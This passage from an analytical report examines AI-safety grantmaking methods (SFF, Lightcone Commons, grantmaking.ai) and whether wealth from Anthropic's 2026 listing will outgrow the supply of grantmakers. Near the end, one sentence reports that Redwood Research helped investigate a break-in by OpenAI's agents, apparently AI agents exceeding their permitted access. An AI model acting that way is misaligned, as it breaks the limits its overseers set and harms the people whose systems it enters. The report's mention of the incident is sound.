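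Scott mostly funds organisations with years of accounts, leaders whom others already know, and services that outsiders can observe, so her team can learn a lot without speaking to the applicant. Much catastrophic-risk money goes to groups that are new or do not yet exist. Her method would best fit the field's few mature organisations. Coefficient's renewal for Epoch AI and its grant to Redwood Research already look somewhat similar. Her method offers little help in deciding which of two unknown founders should get a first $500,000.

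### New platforms and AI assistants

*We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the field will soon receive billions but lacks the grantmakers to handle it, especially for small grants. It proposes a public database of projects where funders can see what experts and other users think of each one. The 2026 grantmaking.ai round aimed to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000 quickly. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026), three reviewers planned to finish 15 days after the priority deadline. If they split the 581 applications evenly, each would review about 194. At ten minutes per application, each reviewer would need about 32 hours, which is feasible but leaves no time to call references.

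Public comments are supposed to supply some of the missing information. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* explains that anyone can review or endorse an application, and that the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to regrant. This should work well for technical mistakes, but probably less well for doubts about a founder's honesty, since few people want to accuse a colleague in public. Grantees also promise to post quarterly updates, so others can follow their progress without the funder having to ask.

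Lightcone Commons tries to fix SFF's procedure. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and worked on SFF's software, announced it in *Lightcone Commons*. Evaluators can skip subjects they don't know and don't have to attend meetings. Applications no longer need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. The Commons planned a round every three months, with recommendations about two months after the first deadline. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027, with decisions in two or three weeks.

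Donors who like the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one donor has $6 million and would give a project up to $400,000, and another has $2 million and would give up to $500,000, they split the first $400,000 three to one. The second donor pays the last $100,000 alone, bringing that donor's total to $200,000.

Donors must still spend time on this. Habryka suggests two or three hours for donors who bring a trusted evaluator, about ten for those choosing among the evaluators on offer, and 50 for those who want to pick projects directly. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 in each round. For fifteen evaluators and four rounds, that makes roughly 2,200 hours in the first year, or a little more than one full-time job. With the two staff Manifund counts, about three people's work would move $60–100 million a year if rounds stay at the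 $15–25 million Habryka expected for the first. That is $20–33 million per person, compared with $23 million on Coefficient's AI teams, excluding their support staff.

Those hours are a minimum, and the evaluators have already spent years learning the field in other jobs. The Commons can use their knowledge with little extra work, but it does not train new people to replace them. Its 2 percent fee also rewards evaluators for attracting donors, regardless of how the grants turn out. An evaluator who persuades donors to follow them with $5 million earns $100,000 before discounts, and would earn less by advising the same donors to wait.

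Both SFF and the Commons use AI to save time. An SFF staff member says the fund added AI to its process in five to ten ways in 2026. One tool suggests improvements to recommenders' notes, using a checklist of seven features that made earlier notes useful. The Commons gives evaluators a generous budget for AI models and lets them devise their own methods. It also shows them a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote the text. Commons staff still do the first screening themselves, reading every application on arrival and rating it from one to five stars.

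Mowshowitz thought better software and AI were already bringing big gains in the 2026 round and could bring many more. The other recommender would have preferred shorter applications that people could read for themselves. Neither SFF nor the Commons appears to have published a test of whether AI assistance improves decisions. A simple test would give experienced recommenders AI summaries of old applications and compare their new ratings with the ones they gave after a full investigation. AI also makes applications easier to write, so recommenders will use some of the time it saves to read more of them.

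### What quick decisions miss

The information most likely to stop a bad grant is often hard to find in an application. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that recommenders by default cannot see what professional grantmakers know about applicants, and that nobody at SFF is responsible for tracking a group from year to year. An organisation could explain away the same missed target every year to a new set of recommenders. Passing on old notes would be an easy remedy, and the Commons plans to show evaluators' earlier comments about an organisation in later rounds.

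Recommenders may also misjudge an applicant's finances. The same critic thought they paid too little attention to how long a group's existing money would last, or to whether Good Ventures would fund the group if SFF did not. If Good Ventures would, SFF's grant may only save Good Ventures money. A grantmaker can often find out with one phone call, but a recommender with 50 applications may never make that call.

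Several funders working separately are also likely to fund projects that others have already rejected. Zvi Mowshowitz warned donors in 2025 that the best opportunities that are easy to recognise probably already have funding, so those still looking for money are on average worse than they appear. A donor who knows why others passed can avoid this problem. One who assumes that the others never noticed an attractive application may fund it without learning that they rejected it over something in the founder's work history.

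Having many independent judges makes mistakes of this kind more likely. Suppose twelve recommenders each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly backing a harmful project. If their errors are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will back it. But unusual good projects also become more likely to find a backer. If each recommender has only a 10 percent chance of recognising one, the chance that at least one does is 72 percent. The method is therefore attractive when a bad grant would only waste money, but dangerous when it could harm people outside the project.

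SFF's 2021 results show one effect of pooling recommenders' choices when good projects are scarce. By Mowshowitz's account, any one recommender in control of the entire $9.6 million in that year's second round would have returned a substantial part of it. Together, they found enough projects to spend almost all of it. This may be because each noticed real opportunities that the others missed, or because the combined grants included each recommender's mistakes.

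SFF recommenders can record a strong objection by publicly disendorsing a grant. In 2024, two of them disendorsed a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, but their objections did not block the recommendation. The Commons likewise gives nobody a veto over another donor's grants, although its staff can refuse to process one. The lack of a veto protects unpopular ideas, but it leaves no obvious way to stop a grant that nearly every other evaluator considers harmful.

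Fixed procedures also encourage applicants to adapt to them. In 2021 SFF's software assumed by default that the value of additional money fell in a straight line to zero at the largest useful sum. An applicant who could use $200,000 therefore did better by presenting a credible plan for $400,000. SFF later let recommenders draw more flexible curves, but drawing them takes skill and time. In 2025 it offered $9.7 million of its recommendations as matching pledges, payable only if other donors contributed. The critic suspected that several recommenders in 2026 left the matching settings unchanged because they did not understand them.

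EA Funds took the opposite approach and gave its new Transformative AI Fund a full-time team. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* attributes another team's success mainly to a leader who went full-time and hired good people. EA Funds was introducing its own team to donors, so it had a reason to stress the value of staff. But it also knew from its own experience with the LTFF that part-time managers can delay decisions.

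### Does SFF only answer applications?

When Alexander asked why Coefficient could not work like SFF, Muehlhauser also replied that, as far as he knew, almost all of SFF's grants were responses to applications, while his own team was moving towards active grantmaking.

He was mostly right about SFF. The $34.3 million in its 2025 round went to groups that had applied, and speculation grants also start with an application. But since 2024 SFF has also had an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for proposals. SFF does not list the committee's total with those of its other rounds, so it is hard to tell how much of its money is given this way.

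SFF also ran a special round in 2024 on features in AI chips that could help enforce rules about how people use the chips. It chose the subject and gave $4.1 million, slightly more than the top of its estimate. Coefficient does something similar when it issues a request for proposals. But applicants to the SFF round still needed to have a team and a plan when they applied.

The Commons lets evaluators recommend groups that never applied, and lets donors give chosen people budgets for immediate grants. If one of these people sends $10,000 to a founder and the next round allocates money to the same project, the first $10,000 of that allocation refills the person's budget. People can therefore keep making grants if they repeatedly back projects that others later support, but they run out of money if they back weak ones. Habryka says this allows more active grantmaking because these people can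 take time to get to know a founder, though he expected few such grants in the first round.

A regranting budget gives a researcher money and the authority to spend it, but not the time to design an organisation and persuade someone to run it. If the researcher already knows the right founder, a conversation may be enough, but a regrantor with a full-time job is unlikely to spend three months searching for one.

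In his reply, Muehlhauser explains why SFF could not replace his team, but not why Coefficient needs so many of its own staff to handle applications. Instead of closing its AI governance call, Coefficient could have sent the applications to a panel of temporary recommenders and capped the size of each grant. Moskovitz has done something similar by putting $29 million into SFF's 2026 round.

### Where less staff time is enough

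Low-staff methods work best when someone trustworthy already has the information needed to judge a grant. Good examples are renewals for established organisations and small first grants by regrantors who know the applicant, where a failure usually costs the donor no more than the grant. These methods can also suit technical research, if enough experts are willing to read proposals and the research is not dangerous. SFF and the Commons also help donors who want to support unusual ideas that a committee would reject.

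These methods work badly for a large first grant to strangers, where the main question is whether the founders can be trusted with a team. Grants for political advocacy, or for research that could help someone build a weapon, need more care than their size suggests, because the harm can reach far beyond the grantee. Secret projects do not fit a process that shows applications to dozens of people. The methods also do little to create organisations that nobody has yet offered to found.

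A funder could delegate its small grants and simpler renewals and have its own staff handle the rest. Many applicants would get an answer sooner, but this would free less staff time than one might expect from the number of grants delegated, because the remaining work takes the most hours per dollar.

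## Will new wealth from AI companies outgrow the supply of grantmakers?

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first developer of leading AI models to list its shares on a stock exchange. Its founders and many of its employees plan to give away part of their new wealth, and some of them care about catastrophic risks. Funders that already report a shortage of staff may soon have far more money to give away. The increase is hard to estimate because the figures in the news mostly describe what people own or intend to give, and a grantmaker could spend very little of that this winter.

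### Pledges and money that can move

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including stock promised to employees but not yet handed over. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. An Associated Press report carried by KSL valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, which implies that the founders' stakes were worth $140 billion. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) puts the stakes at nearly $150 billion, which would make the pledge worth almost $120 billion. Either figure is about three times the March estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, made when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Transformer is an AI publication funded primarily by Coefficient.

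Anthropic employees cannot yet sell or donate most of their shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10 percent on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that, they must commit in writing to the number, price and date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many of them must do so at least 60 days ahead.

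A lock-up, which bars insiders from selling for a period after a listing, also ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, citing the prospectus, reports that up to 1.6 billion shares, worth about $134 billion at the offer price, could become available for sale within 76 days, and up to 3 billion on a single day no later than mid-May 2027. These totals include shares held by former staff and other investors. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

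Anthropic's staff have already sold a little of their stock. In February the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, though buyers reportedly had trouble finding sellers, according to Transformer. The day after Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sold shares worth more than $280 million, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). That is a little over 1 percent of his stake.

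Even a completed gift may not reach a charity for years. Anthropic works with companies such as Daffy that run donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. The donor gives up the shares and takes the tax deduction at once, but can decide later where the money goes. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes a programme for early hires that matched donations three to one, so a gift of $1 million became $4 million. Anthropic says roughly half its employees take part in donation matching. Some of the new wealth is therefore already legally committed to charity, but somebody still has to choose the grants.

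Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund on 18 October and plans to give it 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, worth $75 billion at the offer price. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a foundation, and Anthropic says it will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving. It has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use. It also says much of its public-benefit work, including AI safety research, will stay inside the company. The fund could therefore add little to catastrophic-risk funding even if it becomes one of the largest in the world.

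In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. That total would last 25 years at the foundation's first goal of about $1 billion a year, and Manifund expects only $250 million to go to AI safety in 2026. The foundation also owns 26 percent of OpenAI. Olson values that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. But OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which would make the stake worth $325 billion. OpenAI may go public as early as 2027.

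### The estimate of $37 billion a year

The best-known forecast of what this wealth will mean for charity comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In a May 2026 blog post, she estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. The estimate, which KSL calls napkin math, depends on the companies' valuations and how much their owners intend to give away. *Charitable Wealth*, an opinion column in DT Next, cites a higher figure from the same post, as much as $100 billion a year.

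Other forecasts are close to the lower number. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects roughly $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Berger's figure depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. A philanthropy adviser at the bank JPMorgan expects about $30 billion a year. All three forecasts depend on the value of the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

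A rough check is possible using the three largest known sources.

| | OpenAI worth $500 billion | OpenAI worth $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's planned fund | $75 billion | $75 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion | $325 billion |
| Total | $317 billion | $512 billion |
| Yearly giving at 5 percent | $16 billion | $26 billion |
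| Yearly giving at 10 percent | $32 billion | $51 billion |

American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, though this rule would not apply to Anthropic's fund. Donors could reach $37 billion from these sources alone if they gave away between 7 and 12 percent a year. Employees and investors could supply part of it instead, but nobody appears to have published a total for what they plan to give.

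The estimate covers giving to every cause. Ransohoff expects the new donors to concentrate on the "AI transition" and on questions of meaning and human flourishing. Safety research could fall under the first heading, but so could retraining workers or reforming schools. The clearest sign of interest in catastrophic risks is the overlap between Anthropic and effective altruism, which is hard to measure. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined, though Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November.

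### How many grantmakers would it take?

If we assume that 5 percent of the $37 billion goes to catastrophic-risk work, that work would receive $1.85 billion a year. This equals Manifund's estimate of all AI safety giving in 2026, so it would roughly double the field's funding. The number of grantmakers needed depends on how much money each one grants. The table uses Muehlhauser's optimistic figure of $100 million and the earlier range of $17–33 million, which is based on the head count in Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026).

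| Share of $37 billion | Money a year | At $17 million each | At $33 million each | At $100 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 million | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| 5% | $1.85 billion | 109 | 56 | 19 |
| 20% | $7.4 billion | 435 | 224 | 74 |

Replacing $37 billion with Ransohoff's $100 billion would multiply every entry by 2.7. Raising the donors' share from 1 to 20 percent would multiply an entry by 20, and assuming $100 million per grantmaker instead of $17 million would change it almost sixfold. A funder planning how many people to hire would therefore learn more from asking twenty likely donors what they want to support than from a better estimate of the total.

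The columns also describe different kinds of field. If each grantmaker completes ten grants a year, 19 people would make 190 grants averaging nearly $10 million. That requires 190 organisations that can each use such a sum, and the field doesn't yet have many organisations that large. With 109 people, the same money would go out in 1,090 grants averaging $1.7 million, which leaves room for newcomers but requires perhaps three times the present number of grantmakers.

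Finding the additional grantmakers would take years. If a field of 45 grantmakers grew as fast as Coefficient's catastrophic-risk staff did up to the end of 2025, it would add 56 people in about three years and 109 in four to five. Hiring has probably sped up since then, and part-time evaluators can fill some of the gap. But most employees will be free to sell or give away their shares by the summer of 2027.

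Advising many donors can also take more staff time than advising one who gives the same total. Suppose 500 employees each give $2 million a year, for a total of $1 billion, and each wants 40 hours of advice on what to support. The conversations would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 full-time jobs, before anyone investigated a grant. One founder giving $1 billion might need a few hundred hours. The 500 could avoid most of this work by paying into a pooled fund, and Coefficient now invites donors who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. But donors with strong opinions about AI may not want someone else to choose their grants.

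### Do grantmakers bring in donors?

The scenario treats the amount of money as fixed, but Hazell has argued that more grantmakers might attract more of it. A donor with no time to read proposals may leave shares in an account for years, and this money would not appear as idle in any funder's books. On this view, hiring a grantmaker raises two of the model's limits, staff time and available money.

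The best example comes from animal welfare. Forbes Croatia's *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa* describes how Lewis Bollard, the Coefficient grantmaker for farm animals, went on a podcast popular with AI researchers. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, offered to match up to $250,000 in gifts from listeners. Bollard feared the appeal would fail, so he quietly lined up some donors in advance. Listeners gave the full amount in under two days, and with further matching the appeal raised nearly $2.5 million. He estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the donors had never supported work against factory farming, and most worked at AI companies. He and Patel then began holding informal dinners at companies such as OpenAI. Bollard says he has raised $40 million for farm animals this year.

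These figures are Bollard's own, and they don't show how much the donors would have given to other charities. He also had advantages that an AI safety grantmaker lacks. Patel could tell listeners that one dollar would get ten hens out of cages, while nobody can say how much a dollar lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Bollard has also led Coefficient's animal work for about a decade, so his success is better evidence of what an experienced grantmaker with a public reputation can do than of what the next junior hire could do.

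Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, also thinks that advisers help fundraisers reach donors. He told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but that his relationships with the people who advise such donors were perhaps more important. He said that every fundraiser is about to pursue the people who will soon be billionaires. Those donors have good reason to rely on a few trusted advisers and ignore everyone else.

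Attracting more money does not solve a shortage of staff. A grantmaker who brings in $40 million a year but can handle only $20 million adds $20 million a year to the unspent money. The extra donations help only if they require less staff time per dollar, for example because the donors accept larger grants or rely on another funder's research.

Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, made a simple case for more staff when he told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and that giving does not follow automatically from having money. His organisation matches donors with scientific projects, so he has an interest in making this argument, but history supports him. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, finds that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Soskis expects AI donors to feel more urgency because they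 believe the technology brings both extreme danger and great promise.

### Reasons the money may go elsewhere

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* says the co-founders' pledge covers their personal equity. The pledge is a public promise, and nothing suggests a charity could enforce it in court.

They have not published a timetable for it either. Shares that an employee has already placed in a donor-advised fund are more secure because the donor cannot take them back.

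Donors can also keep their promises without giving anything to catastrophic-risk work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes for a breakthrough against extreme poverty. The column in DT Next urges AI donors to build monuments, museums and public gardens. Catastrophic-risk funders have an advantage with people who work on AI every day and worry about where it is going, but Bollard's dinners show that these people will also listen to appeals for other causes.

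AI wealth may be a poor source of funding for some of the groups that need money most. Transformer quotes a prediction from the Effective Altruism Forum that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer also says that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, are unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic stock. On the day of the listing, safety advocates protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. As a rejected applicant, she has a grievance, and the refusal alone doesn't establish the motive.

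Groups that check AI companies' safety claims face a different problem. Anthropic's safety policy says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy and earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, notes that Anthropic employees could be a major source of donations to the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews. A reviewer that depends on those donors has a reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise. It may have to turn the money down, and could then stay short of funds even while donors in the field have more than they can place. More grantmakers would help such a group only if they found it donors with no stake in the company, and there are fewer of these than there may appear to be. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic, although he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year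 so that they would not profit from it personally.

### Too few policy organisations

Even willing donors may find little to fund in politics. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that American AI safety policy depends on a handful of advocacy groups, most of which follow the same strategy. Only a few have both experienced political staff and a legal structure that lets them accept political money. New donors would therefore either give these groups more than they can use well, which could provoke a backlash, or hold off.

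Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's centre for AI standards. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks the groups were betting that a better deal would come later and were holding together a broad alliance, including labour unions and child safety groups, that would never accept the trade. He calls the bet reasonable but thinks nobody with money was making the opposite bet, so a politician who wanted to try a compromise could expect to be attacked and to get no support.

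Leicht admits he liked the bill, so his complaint about the lack of variety is partly about losing. But the process he describes doesn't depend on the bill. Large groups attract donors through their contacts and track record, then use the donations to build more of both. A grantmaker who only read applications would reinforce this pattern. One who sought out founders might break it, but would need to find people with political reputations, who are rarer than good policy researchers.

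The law limits how much of the new wealth can become the political money that Leicht expects. American charities may not support candidates, so the 80 percent that Anthropic's founders have promised to charity cannot go to campaigns, and neither can money in donor-advised funds. Anthropic has also ruled out political use of its Public Benefit Fund's shares. That leaves the money that employees and founders keep after selling shares and paying tax. It could still be very large compared with the budgets of a few advocacy groups, but the headline figures for philanthropy give little indication of its size.

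### What a fall in share prices would do

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, after a low of $75.61 that day, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). In four trading days, the value of the founders' pledge fell from about $150 billion at the opening price to $102 billion at the low. The $48 billion difference is more than Ransohoff's estimate of a year's giving. Technology shares were falling more widely at the time, so the drop may be weak evidence of the company's long-term worth.

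In October, before the listing, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen wrote questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy and collected comments from about five people. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins with the chance that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's own model, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested having AI systems forecast it properly, but nobody offered a worked-out probability.

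An 80 percent fall would cut the founders' pledge to about $22 billion. If giving fell in proportion, the $1.85 billion in the scenario would drop to $370 million. The fall could also hit the field's current donors. Chen suspects that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth is tied to AI. Redwood Research, with Coefficient's support, helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Stan says of this work that independent checks on AI companies increasingly depend on what those companies are worth.

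One of Chen's commenters wondered whether this would matter, since funding might be worth much less if AI had stalled. That holds if share prices fall because the technology disappoints. But Chen also raised the possibility that a government shuts Anthropic down in favour of a rival's model. AI would then keep advancing while many of the donors worried about it lost their money, and each remaining dollar would be worth more than before.

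Funders that hire now, before the new money arrives, are taking a fairly small risk. In the earlier illustration, a new grantmaker produced a gain worth eight times the cost of employing them. If that gain depends entirely on the new money, the hire breaks even when the money has a one in eight chance of arriving. Grantees have more to lose, because an organisation that doubles its staff in response to a pledge must dismiss people if the pledge shrinks. They would still be safer than the groups that relied on FTX. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a biosecurity project and has written about the coming donations, points out that money from legitimately earned shares would not be clawed back after a crash, so grantees could keep what they had already received.
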